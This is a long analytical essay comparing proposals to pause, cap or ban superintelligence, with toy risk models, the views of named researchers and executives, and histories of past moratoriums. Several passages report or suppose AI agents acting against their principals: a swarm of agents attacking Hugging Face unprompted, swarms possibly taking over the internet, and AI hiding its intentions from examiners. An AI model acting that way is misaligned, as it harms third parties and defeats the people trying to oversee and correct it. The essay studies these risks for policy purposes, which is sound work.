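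The boundary may also be hard to enforce. Regulators can measure how much computation a company uses, but developers can get more capability from the same amount by improving their algorithms or giving a model software tools. Aguirre says that training a new model takes considerably less computation if developers start from an existing one. He also thinks that many highly capable systems, running fast and in parallel, would probably amount to a superhuman system even if none of them was superhuman alone. A fixed limit on computation would therefore protect less each year, and regulators would have to keep lowering it.

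The Gate has become harder to place. In November 2023 Aguirre put it significantly beyond the best systems of the time, but developers have made three years of progress since then. If governments closed it at the original level, they might have to withdraw models that people already use. Closing it at today's frontier would allow more capable systems than he had in mind.

Even a small yearly chance that someone crosses the boundary and builds superintelligence can add substantially to the risk of catastrophe. Suppose that chance is 0.5 percent a year, and that a crossing is as likely to cause a catastrophe as to end all other dangers. If those other dangers carry a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe each year, the total risk over a century is about 26 percent, compared with about 10 percent if nobody crosses the boundary.

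Aguirre expects the permitted systems to be very disruptive and does not claim they would be safe, but he thinks good governance could manage the risks. The main attraction of his plan is that people could have the benefits of narrow AI immediately, without waiting for anyone to learn how to control superintelligence.

### Proving safety before building

Aguirre would prefer any later superintelligence to be "provably" safe. In computer science, such a proof shows mathematically that a program always behaves as its specification requires. In 2009 researchers completed one for seL4, the core of an operating system. seL4 has fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and the proof took about 20 person-years.

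It is much harder to prove anything about a large AI model, because its behavior depends on billions of numbers set by training. Someone would also have to specify mathematically what counts as harming humanity. The proof would hold only if its description of the world were accurate. For example, a system proven never to release any pathogen on a list might still release one that nobody had listed.

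The Statement on Superintelligence sets a looser condition: scientific consensus that the work will be safe. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI in the Trump White House, objects that nobody could show that a superintelligence is safe without building it. If he is right, the condition can never be met.

People can sometimes establish that a technology is safe before they test it. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they calculated that it could not. But in 1954 the hydrogen bomb in the American Castle Bravo test exploded with about two and a half times the expected force, because its designers had misjudged how one form of lithium would react. Both groups could draw on a well-developed science of nuclear reactions, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of how a superintelligence would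 behave.

Supporters of a ban can also accept Ball's premise and draw the opposite conclusion. If the only way to find out whether a machine will kill everyone is to switch it on, that is a good reason not to. Regulators do let companies test drugs on people before the drugs are proven safe, but the first trials involve a few volunteers, whereas a superintelligence would put everyone at risk.

A more promising reply is that researchers could gather evidence from weaker systems and increase capability step by step, which would give them strong evidence but never certainty. To be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than 1 percent of the time, they would need about 300 independent tests without a failure. Even then, the result would apply only to that system under the conditions tested, and a stronger model might behave differently. Ball's objection is therefore strong against anyone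 who demands proof, but much weaker against people who would accept a small remaining risk.

Nobody knows how long a proof would take, or whether one is possible. If the chance of finding one each year is *q* and the annual background hazard is *h*, the chance that the proof comes before a catastrophe is *q* / (*q* + *h*). With a hazard of 0.1 percent and a *q* of 1 percent, that chance is 91 percent, and the average wait is about 90 years. If *q* is 0.1 percent, the chance falls to 50 percent, which is no better than launching at once with a 50 percent step risk.

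### Making people smarter first

Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer to raise human intelligence before anyone attempts superintelligence. They hope that people much smarter than today's best researchers could work out how to build it safely. This has an advantage over asking an untested AI to solve the problem. Enhanced people would still have human emotions and upbringings, so nobody would have to give them human values from scratch.

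The science is a long way from producing such people. Parents who use in vitro fertilization can already choose among embryos with the help of genetic scores, and a few companies offer scores for intelligence. Suppose a score explained 10 percent of the variation in IQ, which has a standard deviation of 15 points. The top-scoring embryo of ten would then average about 5 points more than its siblings:

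15 × √0.1 × 1.54 / √2 ≈ 5

Here 1.54 is the average number of standard deviations by which the best of ten random draws exceeds the mean, and the √2 accounts for siblings being more alike than strangers. A gain of five points might help a child at school, but it would not produce a new kind of scientist.

Achieving larger gains by editing embryos would require changing many genes at once, because thousands of variants each have a tiny effect on intelligence. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited, but he had targeted only one gene, and a court later sent him to prison. Scientists could instead select embryos over several generations in the laboratory, using eggs and sperm grown from stem cells. Researchers have bred mice from such eggs, but nobody has done the same with humans. Enhancing adults would be faster if it worked, but no treatment has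 greatly raised the intelligence of a healthy adult.

Any method that starts with embryos also has to wait for the children to grow up. If the technology took ten years to develop and the first enhanced researchers began work at 25, they would start in 35 years. Suppose the step risk is 50 percent today, the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year, and the enhanced researchers, once they start, reduce the remaining step risk by 10 percent a year. If ordinary researchers reduce it by only 1 percent a year, humanity's chance of survival is at most 77 percent without enhancement. With enhancement, the chance is 92 percent at the best launch date, which is in about 71 years. But if ordinary researchers reduce the step risk by 5 percent a year, enhancement raises the chance only from 92 to 94 percent.

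So the plan makes most sense to someone who thinks today's researchers have little hope of solving the problem, which is roughly what Yudkowsky and Soares believe. It also has dangers, since very intelligent people could invent new weapons faster, and some might want to build superintelligence recklessly. Most people now alive would die before the launch, so the plan offers them little.

### Slowing some technologies and speeding others

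Bostrom has long argued for differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. Governments could, for example, favor vaccines over risky research on pathogens. They could also fund work on understanding and controlling AI models while limiting work that only makes models more capable.

The survival model shows how much this could help. The table again assumes a step risk of 50 percent today.

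| Background hazard per year | Safety progress per year | Best wait | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 65 years | 92% |
| 0.05% | 5% | 78 years | 95% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 39 years | 95% |
| 0.05% | 10% | 46 years | 97% |

Halving the existential risk from causes other than AI would raise the chance of survival as much as doubling the rate of safety progress, because if AI is launched at the best time, that chance depends only on the ratio of the two rates. But doubling safety progress would also shorten the wait for AI, whereas halving the other risks would lengthen it. This would give a government that cared about people alive today as well as future generations a further reason to fund AI safety research.

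As with research on viruses, the same discovery in AI can often both reduce risk and add to it. Some of the researchers who developed ways to train AI models on human ratings wanted the models to follow people's wishes more closely. The technique also made chatbots much more useful, which helped start the commercial race to build better ones.

Differential development does not remove the step risk, and its full effects might take decades to appear. But much of it can start now and would be worthwhile under almost any policy on AI.

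### Pacing

Some heads of AI companies want to keep building more capable systems, but more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes developing AI at a rate that lets safety work keep up. He says this does not mean halting training or technical progress. His plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

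In 2023, Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense. Models could not yet act coherently on their own or deceive people to any great extent, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. He now calls models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Two developments in 2026 also persuaded him that a slowdown was urgent. AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

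Amodei believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. That would require very productive safety research. To cut a 50 percent step risk to 25 percent in two years, researchers would have to remove it at a rate of about 35 percent a year. At 5 percent a year, two years would lower it only to about 45 percent.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned the idea into five principles for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists them as risk assessments before training or internal use, independent testing with government power to block unsafe models, embedded evaluators, a waiting period before a powerful new model helps build its successor, and safety standards that companies must meet before going further. The waiting period would be 60 to 90 days, and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期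 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that regulators could extend it.

The waiting period would matter most if AI research became extremely fast. With a 90-day wait, a company could go through at most about four generations of models a year, however quickly its AI worked. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which would allow up to 26 a year. During those 14 days, the company can still use the new model for safety and security research, according to Mynavi News. But the wait does not limit how much more capable each generation is than the last.

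Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Smaller research projects have continued, so this is not a complete halt to development. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei calls six weeks substantial in an industry where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The same article cites METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The company would have to spread a year of progress at that speed over two years just to return to its earlier pace.

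Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first, and he expects the technology to bring great benefits. He also believes that people can build it safely, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. He grants that the risks can never be "precisely zero" but thinks good choices can make them very small.

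The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this without explaining why he believes it or how he would find out if he were wrong. The fear of authoritarian states is an argument against stopping alone, so thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause by everyone. He also doubts that some of the safeguards would work. A company that wanted to evade the rules could write risk reports that looked adequate, and companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Casar responded to the essay more simply, saying that AI too powerful for humans to control should be illegal.

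### Limits relative to human intelligence

On the day Amodei published his principles, OpenAI proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and gave human control as a reason. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and his co-authors would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

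The limits could rise as safeguards improved or people became more capable, but developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before crossing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. The company warns that even a well-designed AI that tries to do what people want may be hard to control if they cannot understand what it is doing.

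OpenAI suggests tracking progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely options, so a lower number is better. Perplexity is easy to calculate, and Aguirre observed that models that got better at predicting words also got better at many tasks that seemed unrelated. But he added that nobody could easily foresee which new abilities would appear. Two models with the same perplexity can also differ greatly in what they do if one has better tools or more training in acting on its own, so OpenAI would use other tests as well.

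A limit on each model might also fail to limit what many models can do together. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked as a group. If a company ran a million copies of a system no smarter than a good scientist, people might lose control of the group even though every copy was under the limit.

The two companies' positions are fairly close. Amodei's fifth principle would also let governments block models that pass a capability threshold without matching safety improvements, but he does not define the thresholds by comparison with people. Both companies sell AI and would benefit from rules that let them continue. However, A News reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September. It also reports that the company cites the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards.

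Limiting AI to near human level would keep much of its help with science, but give up whatever only a far more capable system could do. How long the limit would last would depend on how fast safeguards improved.

### A monthly limit with a deadline

The AI Futures Project suggests capping the existential risk each company may create in a month, for example at 1 percent. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan examines what happens when a government combines such a cap with a deadline meant to keep a rival from taking the lead. In his main scenario, development takes 18 months at full speed, and no stage may arrive more than 12 months late.

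The danger in any month comes from using the current model and from advancing to a stronger one, and safety knowledge reduces both:

monthly hazard = (hazard from use + hazard from advancing) × *e*^(−*S*)

*S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and the hazard halves each time *S* rises by about 0.69. Without any safety knowledge, the hazard from using the final model would be about 57 times the monthly limit, so researchers would have to halve it nearly six times. Even if a company spent all its computing power on safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months at the productivity Gan assumes, for a total of about 17 months, which is within the 30-month deadline. But if research were half as productive, the same work would take at least 34 months, and no plan could meet both the hazard limit and the deadline.

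The plan that lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 8 percent can satisfy both. For the first year, the company uses all its computing power for safety research. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so it can then repeat the original 18-month development with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety research. Customers get nothing until the end of the 30 months, so they lose about 13 percent of the value of five years of service.

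This plan stays within the limit if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. The 8 percent risk is calculated at that lower productivity. The 75 percent risk for development at full speed is based on the full assumed productivity, so the difference would be larger if both used the lower level.

A monthly limit does not guarantee a small total risk. Gan limits the combined hazard from three companies to about 4.9 percent a month, and a year at that level would carry a 45 percent chance of catastrophe. The plan's total risk is only 8 percent because the hazard doesn't reach the limit until the very end. Gan also assumes that companies obey the rules and that the danger ends once development is complete.

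The result depends mainly on the productivity of safety research, which Gan had to infer from a single judgment by the AI Futures Project. The project judged that outside assessors with power to cap each company's risk could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. Gan treated this as the effect of a year's pause and calculated that each month of research at normal funding must remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard. He acknowledges that Amodei's argument about better models to study gives reason for optimism, but says regulators cannot base a guarantee on it.

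### Comparing the routes

The assumed rate of 8.3 percent a month is about 64 percent a year, compared with 5 percent in the survival model's main example. The two rates lead to very different advice. The table shows humanity's chance of survival under the simple survival model, with an initial step risk of 75 percent and a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year.

| Launch | If research removes 5% of the risk a year | If research removes 64% a year |
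|---|---|---|
| At once | 25% | 25% |
| After 30 months | 34% | 94% |
| After 10 years | 54% | 99% |
| After 65 years | 91% | 94% |

Launching too early is again the worse mistake for a government that does not know how fast research will progress. If it waited 65 years and research turned out to be fast, humanity's chance of survival would be about 5 percentage points below the best possible. If it launched after 30 months and research turned out to be slow, that chance would be nearly 60 points below the best possible.

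If the background hazard is higher, at 1 percent a year, a ten-year wait is better than a 65-year wait unless the government is almost certain that research will be slow. The ten-year wait gives about a 49 percent chance of survival if research is slow and 90 percent if it is fast, while the 65-year wait gives about 51 or 52 percent in either case.

Building superintelligence soon carries its own risk, so the lack of a risk-free route doesn't justify it, although some people argue that it does. In the table, launching at once gives the lowest chance of survival at both rates. It would be the best choice if the step risk were already very low, or if waiting barely reduced it.

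Governments can also combine the routes. They could improve DNA screening and indoor air quality, use narrow AI for vaccines, and slow general-purpose systems while researchers learn how productive safety work is. If that work goes badly, they could slow development further or fall back on narrow AI alone. They would have no such second chance after a failed launch of superintelligence, and Aguirre thinks there would very probably be no going back even from a launch that did not immediately end in disaster. But for people who want the benefits of superintelligence eventually, waiting keeps its advantage only if the halt can end when the evidence improves.

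## Would a long moratorium become permanent?

Moratoriums on other technologies have lasted from seven months to more than fifty years, and people could rarely tell at the start how long they would last. On the impersonal view, humanity loses little from an AI halt that eventually ends, but might lose most of its future if the halt is permanent.

The highest chance of permanence worth accepting on that view depends on how much safer the halt would make superintelligence. Suppose it would lower the step risk from *p*₀ to *p*₁, the background hazard is negligible, and a permanent ban would forfeit the long-term future. The limit is then

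1 − (1 − *p*₀) / (1 − *p*₁)

This gives the earlier limit of about 11 percent for a halt that halves a 20 percent risk. The limit rises to 33 percent for a halt that halves a 50 percent risk, and to 90 percent for one that lowers the risk from 95 to 50 percent. So people who think superintelligence would almost certainly be fatal can reasonably support a halt that will probably never end, as long as they expect it to reduce the risk a lot.

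### Barnett's case against an indefinite pause

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), the AI researcher Matthew Barnett put the chance that society will impose an indefinite halt at 10 to 50 percent. He defined such a halt as legal restrictions that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed, predictable end date. He defined advanced AI as systems that can do nearly all human intellectual work for less than $25 an hour.

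These percentages can't be compared with the limits above, because a halt that ended after 15 years could meet Barnett's definition. He thought a truly permanent ban was possible but not particularly plausible. His estimate also includes halts that are indefinite from the start, so it doesn't measure the chance that a short pause would become a long one.

Barnett thought a temporary pause would probably be extended by default. An AI system might hide its intentions even from people who examined it closely, so he doubted that anyone could prove a new system safe within decades. People who feared for their jobs or disliked change might also support an extension. And a long pause could create an overhang, a stock of unused hardware or methods that would let AI advance abruptly once the pause ended, so ending it would seem more dangerous the longer it lasted.

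Barnett was unsure whether a brief pause would do good or harm, but he expected an indefinite one to do net harm, because extra time for safety research becomes less valuable as a pause goes on while the harms of delay keep growing. People would wait longer for wealth and cures, and he thought governments would probably have to create a global police state to maintain the halt for more than a few decades.

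Barnett also disputed Bostrom's argument in *Astronomical Waste* that a small reduction in existential risk is worth an enormous delay. He said this assumes the delay would not change what our descendants value. If human values are so fragile that AI developers could easily fail to reproduce them, they might also be lost over a million years of cultural and biological change. This objection is good against a million-year delay but much weaker against a fifty-year one.

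Barnett's conclusion also depends on his optimism about AI. He pointed out that GPT-4 seemed to understand human morality about as well as an ordinary adult, and he expected commercial incentives to produce systems more ethical than most people. The unprompted attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is evidence against relying on those incentives. Someone who thinks the step risk is much higher than Barnett does could accept his whole account of how pauses get extended and still want a pause.

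### What happened to earlier moratoriums

Barnett divides past moratoriums into those that ended soon and those that became indefinite bans. His examples of short ones include the halts on recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 and on gain-of-function research in 2014. His examples of indefinite ones include the bans on above-ground nuclear testing, human cloning and germ-line editing, which changes genes that later generations inherit.

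In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues to stop some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because the resulting bacteria might escape and cause disease. Seven months later, at the Asilomar conference in California, scientists agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. They had found ways to contain it, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. Federal guidelines followed in 1976, and officials relaxed them over the next few years as the experiments proved safer than many had feared.

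A moratorium can be lifted and later followed by another, as happened with gain-of-function research. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding new experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious. It lifted the halt in December 2017, once it had a system for reviewing proposals. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new pause until a stricter policy was in place.

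Nuclear testing fits Barnett's classification poorly. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and the United States soon followed. A separate treaty in 1963 created the lasting ban, which was easier to accept because it still allowed underground tests.

Many countries banned human cloning after scientists announced Dolly the sheep in 1997. The technique was unsafe, most people found the idea repugnant, and few wanted to use it. In 2019 a group of scientists called for a moratorium, perhaps five years long, on the birth of gene-edited babies. In 2025 three professional organizations called for a ten-year moratorium. Each proposal had a time limit, but together they would have kept gene-edited births off limits until 2035.

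Barnett cites Germany as a case where a short halt grew into a longer one. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the government suspended a plan to extend the life of its nuclear reactors and shut the oldest ones, at first for three months. That summer parliament voted to close all of them, and the last three shut in April 2023. But Germany had already passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002 and had weakened it only a few months before the accident, so the moratorium mostly restored an earlier policy.

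California's nuclear law is a closer parallel to the demand that AI be proven safe. In 1976 the state banned new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a proven way to permanently dispose of their most dangerous waste. Fifty years later the federal government still has no permanent site for this waste. Wisconsin passed a similar law in the 1980s but repealed it in 2016, while the waste problem was still unsolved.

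The United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of the noise of sonic booms. The rule limited speed instead of noise, so even a quiet supersonic airliner would have been illegal, and manufacturers had little reason to develop one. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to repeal the ban. A law against AI above a certain level of capability could have the same flaw if it made no allowance for safer systems.

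| What was halted | How long | Economic value | Military value | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | 7 months | High, though mostly in the future | Some | Hard |
| Gain-of-function research with US funding | 3 years, then again from 2025 | Low | Some | Easy for funded work |
| Nuclear tests above ground | 3 years, then a treaty from 1963 | Low | High, but underground tests remained legal | Easy |
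| Human cloning and germ-line editing | Since the 1990s in many countries | Low so far | Very low | Hard |
| Nuclear power in Germany | Since 2011 | Moderate, with substitutes | Low | Easy |
| Civilian supersonic flight over US land | Over 50 years | Low | None, since military aircraft were exempt | Very easy |

In the longest halts, people gave up little money or military advantage, or had a reasonable substitute. Superintelligence could be worth far more to companies and armies than anything in the table, so a ban on it would probably be harder to maintain. Checking compliance would be easier than for cloning as long as training required huge data centers, but harder once a small team could do the work. But the recombinant DNA moratorium ended quickly because scientists could resume with low-risk experiments and learn from them. If nobody can test superintelligence safely, a halt on it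 might be harder to end.

We cannot estimate how often moratoriums become permanent from six cases chosen because they are well known, but the cases do show that the original end date is a poor guide to how long a moratorium will last.

### How postponement could repeat itself

Bostrom suggests that hyperbolic discounting might lead people to keep postponing a launch. People who discount this way give much more weight to what happens now than to what happens slightly later, but hardly distinguish between two dates in the distant future. His example is a swimmer who has decided to go in but stops at the edge of the cold water.

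Suppose the danger and fear of launching superintelligence feel like a harm of 10 on launch day, and the benefits feel like a gain of 15 a year later. People discount each by dividing it by one plus the number of years until it arrives. Ten years before launch, the harm counts as 10/11, or about 0.9, and the gain as 15/12, or 1.25, so they plan to launch. On launch day, the harm counts as 10 and the gain as only 7.5, so they postpone the launch for another ten years. With a constant discount rate, they would make the same decision on both dates.

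A moratorium could also be extended repeatedly without any inconsistency if each new group of people in charge were healthy enough to prefer waiting several decades. In Bostrom's life-expectancy model, however, the extensions would eventually end if research kept making AI safer. With safety progress of 5 percent a year, people with 60 years left to live should launch once the step risk falls to about 24 percent, and a new group with 60 years left would agree.

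The delay could become endless if research stalled. Suppose the step risk stayed at 40 percent and people discounted the future at 3 percent a year. People with 60 years left would accept a risk of at most 34 percent, so they would refuse to launch, as would each later group with 60 years left. The average person, with 40 years left, would accept up to 44 percent. Most political leaders are over 50 and have fewer years left, so self-interest should make them more willing to launch than the public.

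Bostrom thinks a moratorium is less likely to last too long if officials adopt it for practical reasons than if it follows a mass campaign that stigmatizes the idea of superintelligence. After such a campaign, a politician who proposed lifting the moratorium might seem reckless regardless of the evidence. But governments may never adopt a strong moratorium without a mass campaign, so the moratorium's supporters cannot easily avoid this risk.

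### Three kinds of pause

The risk that a pause becomes permanent also depends on who starts it. Bostrom compares a leading developer that slows down on its own, a government that imposes a moratorium, and an international agreement. He gives no probabilities, but his account implies that the risk rises in that order.

A developer that is ahead of its competitors can use its lead to pause and take extra precautions. The pause ends when a competitor catches up, unless that competitor also agrees to stop. Bostrom thinks any lead is now only a few months, so such a pause would probably be short.

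A government moratorium can last much longer, and may stay in force after the reasons for it have gone. But developers in other countries could keep working on AI, which would put pressure on the government to lift the moratorium.

A strictly enforced worldwide prohibition would remove that pressure by stopping AI development everywhere, so Bostrom thinks it carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent. But a weakly enforced prohibition would leave development to covert programs and the least cooperative states. The features that make a halt effective are largely the ones that make it hard to end. Bostrom considers a limited deal between the United States and China more promising. Both countries would suspend large training runs for a fixed period, and inspectors would check that their biggest data centers were idle.

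### What a lasting ban would need

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne ask how humanity could survive AI for several thousand years. One possibility is that it bans research into more powerful systems. To work for that long, the ban would have to be an equilibrium, meaning that nobody able to break it would have enough reason to do so.

Stopping AI development requires decision-makers to believe that AI is extremely dangerous, judge that the danger outweighs the benefits, and coordinate with one another. But there is no consensus about the danger, and the benefits are tempting. Stopping also gets harder as AI becomes part of the economy and people's private lives. Even if every government thought AI too dangerous, each might keep developing it because its rivals would create the risk anyway.

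Cappelen and colleagues see several ways to overcome these obstacles. People might reflect on the danger and change their minds, as they did about slavery, or AI systems might persuade people to stop. A serious accident could also convince governments and give them an obvious point to agree on. The accident would have to be large, clearly the fault of an AI system, and hard to blame on something developers could fix. The attack on Hugging Face was clearly the work of AI agents, but companies have treated it as a problem that better safeguards can solve.

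The philosophers cite nuclear power as evidence that accidents can stop a technology, writing that the United States has built no nuclear plant from scratch since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. This is true only if one excludes plants that were already under construction and new reactors at existing plants, such as two that opened in Georgia in 2023 and 2024. Power companies had also cancelled orders before the accident because of rising costs. Deadly accidents don't always stop a technology, since cars kill over a million people a year and remain legal.

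None of the bans in these examples has shaped a technology for a thousand years. For a ban to have even a 50 percent chance of lasting that long, its chance of ending in any given year would have to be no more than about 0.07 percent. This should discourage people who want a ban to protect humanity from AI forever, and reassure people who fear that a ban would lead to permanent stagnation.

### Why a ban might end

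Competition is the main reason to expect a ban to end. Suppose five countries can build superintelligence, and each has a 3 percent chance of abandoning the ban in any year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five keep the ban for 50 years is about 0.05 percent. If only one country could build it, the chance that it keeps the ban that long would be about 22 percent. Bostrom agrees that competition would probably prevent endless postponement, and worries more about a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion.

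Falling costs would make a moratorium easier to break. Barnett notes that the price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945. Researchers have estimated that better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given level of performance in computer vision about every nine months. If both trends continued, a system that costs $10 billion to train today would cost less than $100,000 to train in ten years. A ban would probably slow both trends, especially if it covered chips and published research.

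Competition makes a permanent ban less likely, but partly by making it more likely that a country will break the ban and launch AI recklessly. Governments would lift a ban when they thought the risk had fallen far enough, whereas the first country to break it might be the one least concerned about safety.

Supporters of a ban can also point out that, unlike extinction, it can be reversed. Americans wrote the prohibition of alcohol into their Constitution, which is extremely hard to amend, yet they repealed it in 1933, after less than 14 years. If a ban on AI had a 2 percent chance of repeal each year, it would last about 50 years on average. With a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the chance of a catastrophe before repeal would be about 5 percent. If the yearly chance of repeal were only 0.1 percent, that chance would rise to 50 percent.

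This is a strong reason to prefer a ban to a launch that might kill everyone, but it assumes that people remain free to change their minds. Repeal could become nearly impossible if enforcing the ban helped create a tyranny, or if people came to see life without advanced AI as natural. Barnett thinks this could happen over centuries. Even if the ban were repealed, it would be too late for those who had died while it was in force.

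A pause can also make later pauses better, because governments would already have inspectors, rules and experience, and AI systems built after the first pause might be safer and more useful for research. The gain-of-function pause of 2014 left a review system behind. The researcher Tom Davidson doubts that a pause would always help later ones. He thinks almost nothing useful would have come from a pause soon after the release of GPT-4, and fears that people would refuse to pause again if they saw no benefit the first time. For the same total delay, he would rather slow development than stop it, so that developers can deal with problems as they appear.

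### Building in a way out

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, so a moratorium with such a clause could not become permanent through neglect. In 1994 the United States banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban lapsed in 2004 when Congress did not renew it. But legislators can also keep renewing a temporary law. Since 2015 Congress has used annual spending laws to stop regulators from considering trials of gene-edited embryos, and it has repeatedly renewed the restriction.

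A sunset clause could end a halt before AI is safe. Suppose a moratorium lasts ten years at a time and has an 80 percent chance of renewal each time. It would have only about a 1 percent chance of lasting 200 years, but also only a 33 percent chance of lasting 60. In the survival model's main example, a launch after ten years would carry a 30 percent risk, compared with 2 percent after the best wait of 65 years. Someone who expected rapid safety progress would have much less reason to worry about a ten-year term.

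A review date requires officials to reconsider the halt, but the halt continues unless they act to end it. It is therefore less likely to end by accident than a halt with an expiry date, though political pressure or a misleadingly favorable report could still end it. A review date also offers weaker protection against permanence, because people would blame officials for a disaster that followed the lifting of the ban, but few would blame them for cures that went undiscovered while it remained.

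Ending a halt when evidence shows that safety criteria have been met is in principle better than ending it on a set date, because the right time to launch depends on the remaining risk. But the criteria are hard to choose. California's condition for new nuclear plants shows how a demanding criterion can turn a moratorium into a ban, and Bostrom doubts that regulators could define sensible criteria for AI precisely enough. Looser criteria could let a dangerous system through. If a test wrongly passes a dangerous system 10 percent of the time, and developers submit a new dangerous system every year, the chance that at least one passes within ten years is about 65 percent.

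Legislators could combine these safeguards. They could set a minimum term long enough for research to make progress, then require a vote to renew the halt, and raise the permitted level of capability in small steps if the vote failed. Raising the limit gradually would also reduce the jump in capability from an overhang. The biologists at Asilomar did something similar when they let the safest experiments resume first and demanded stronger containment for the others. Legislators could tighten the rules again if something went wrong with a weaker AI system, but perhaps not if it went wrong with the first superintelligence.

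## What dangers would enforcing a ban create?

A ban on superintelligence protects people only if governments can enforce it almost everywhere, and enforcement could itself do great harm. It could start a war or help create a tyranny that nobody could overthrow. If governments enforced the ban poorly, the first superintelligence might come from a secret program whose developers had little interest in safety.

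### A draft of a worldwide ban

In November 2025, the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published a draft treaty with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and either could veto its decisions. The halt would last until people could build superintelligence safely, which the team thinks might take decades.

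The draft forbids training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which is a tenth of the threshold in the House bill and less than some developers were already using in 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission.

Owners would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (a leading Nvidia chip) to a declared facility, where inspectors could check how it is used. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. People could keep using today's chatbots, because that doesn't involve training a new model.

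The draft would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and work on better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Inspectors would interview AI researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in some organizations. The team estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, so monitoring them would be a much smaller job than monitoring the public.

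### Could enforcement lead to tyranny?

A totalitarian government tries to control nearly every part of its subjects' lives. Most of those in the twentieth century did not last. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany after 12 years, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, partly because its people knew that life was better elsewhere. A totalitarian world government would have no foreign enemies or richer neighbors. If it could also find its opponents before they organized, it might last as long as humanity does. Such a regime would count as an existential catastrophe even though people would survive, because they would lose almost everything they could have achieved in freedom.

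In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Belrose argues that the global institutions needed to enforce a pause would make permanent tyranny unacceptably likely. In a discussion of the essay, she estimated a 30 to 40 percent chance of tyranny if governments enforced a worldwide pause, but only a 1 or 2 percent existential risk from failing to align AI.

On those figures a worldwide pause is a terrible idea, but that conclusion depends heavily on her low estimate of the risk from AI. In the survival model's main example, a 65-year wait raises humanity's chance of survival from 50 to 92 percent. If the wait also carried a 35 percent chance of permanent tyranny, the chance of a good outcome would be about 60 percent, still higher than the 50 percent without a wait. If the risk today is 20 percent instead of 50, the best wait is about 46 years, and it is worthwhile only if the chance of permanent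 tyranny is below about 15 percent.

Barnett fears that a ban would lead to a global police state because the cost of AI is falling. By one estimate of the brain's computing power, people should eventually be able to train a human-level system with about 10²⁴ operations, which is the limit in the MIRI draft. Barnett put the cost of that much computation at about $1 million in 2023. He compares a country that breaks the ban to a tax haven. Governments have failed for years to eliminate tax havens, and the rewards for developing advanced AI would be much larger.

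MIRI's team estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by two-thirds each year. If that continued, inspectors who began by watching groups of 16 chips would have to watch single chips after about two and a half years, and computers no more powerful than today's phones in less than ten. The team doubts that anyone could do this and thinks it would be wrong to try.

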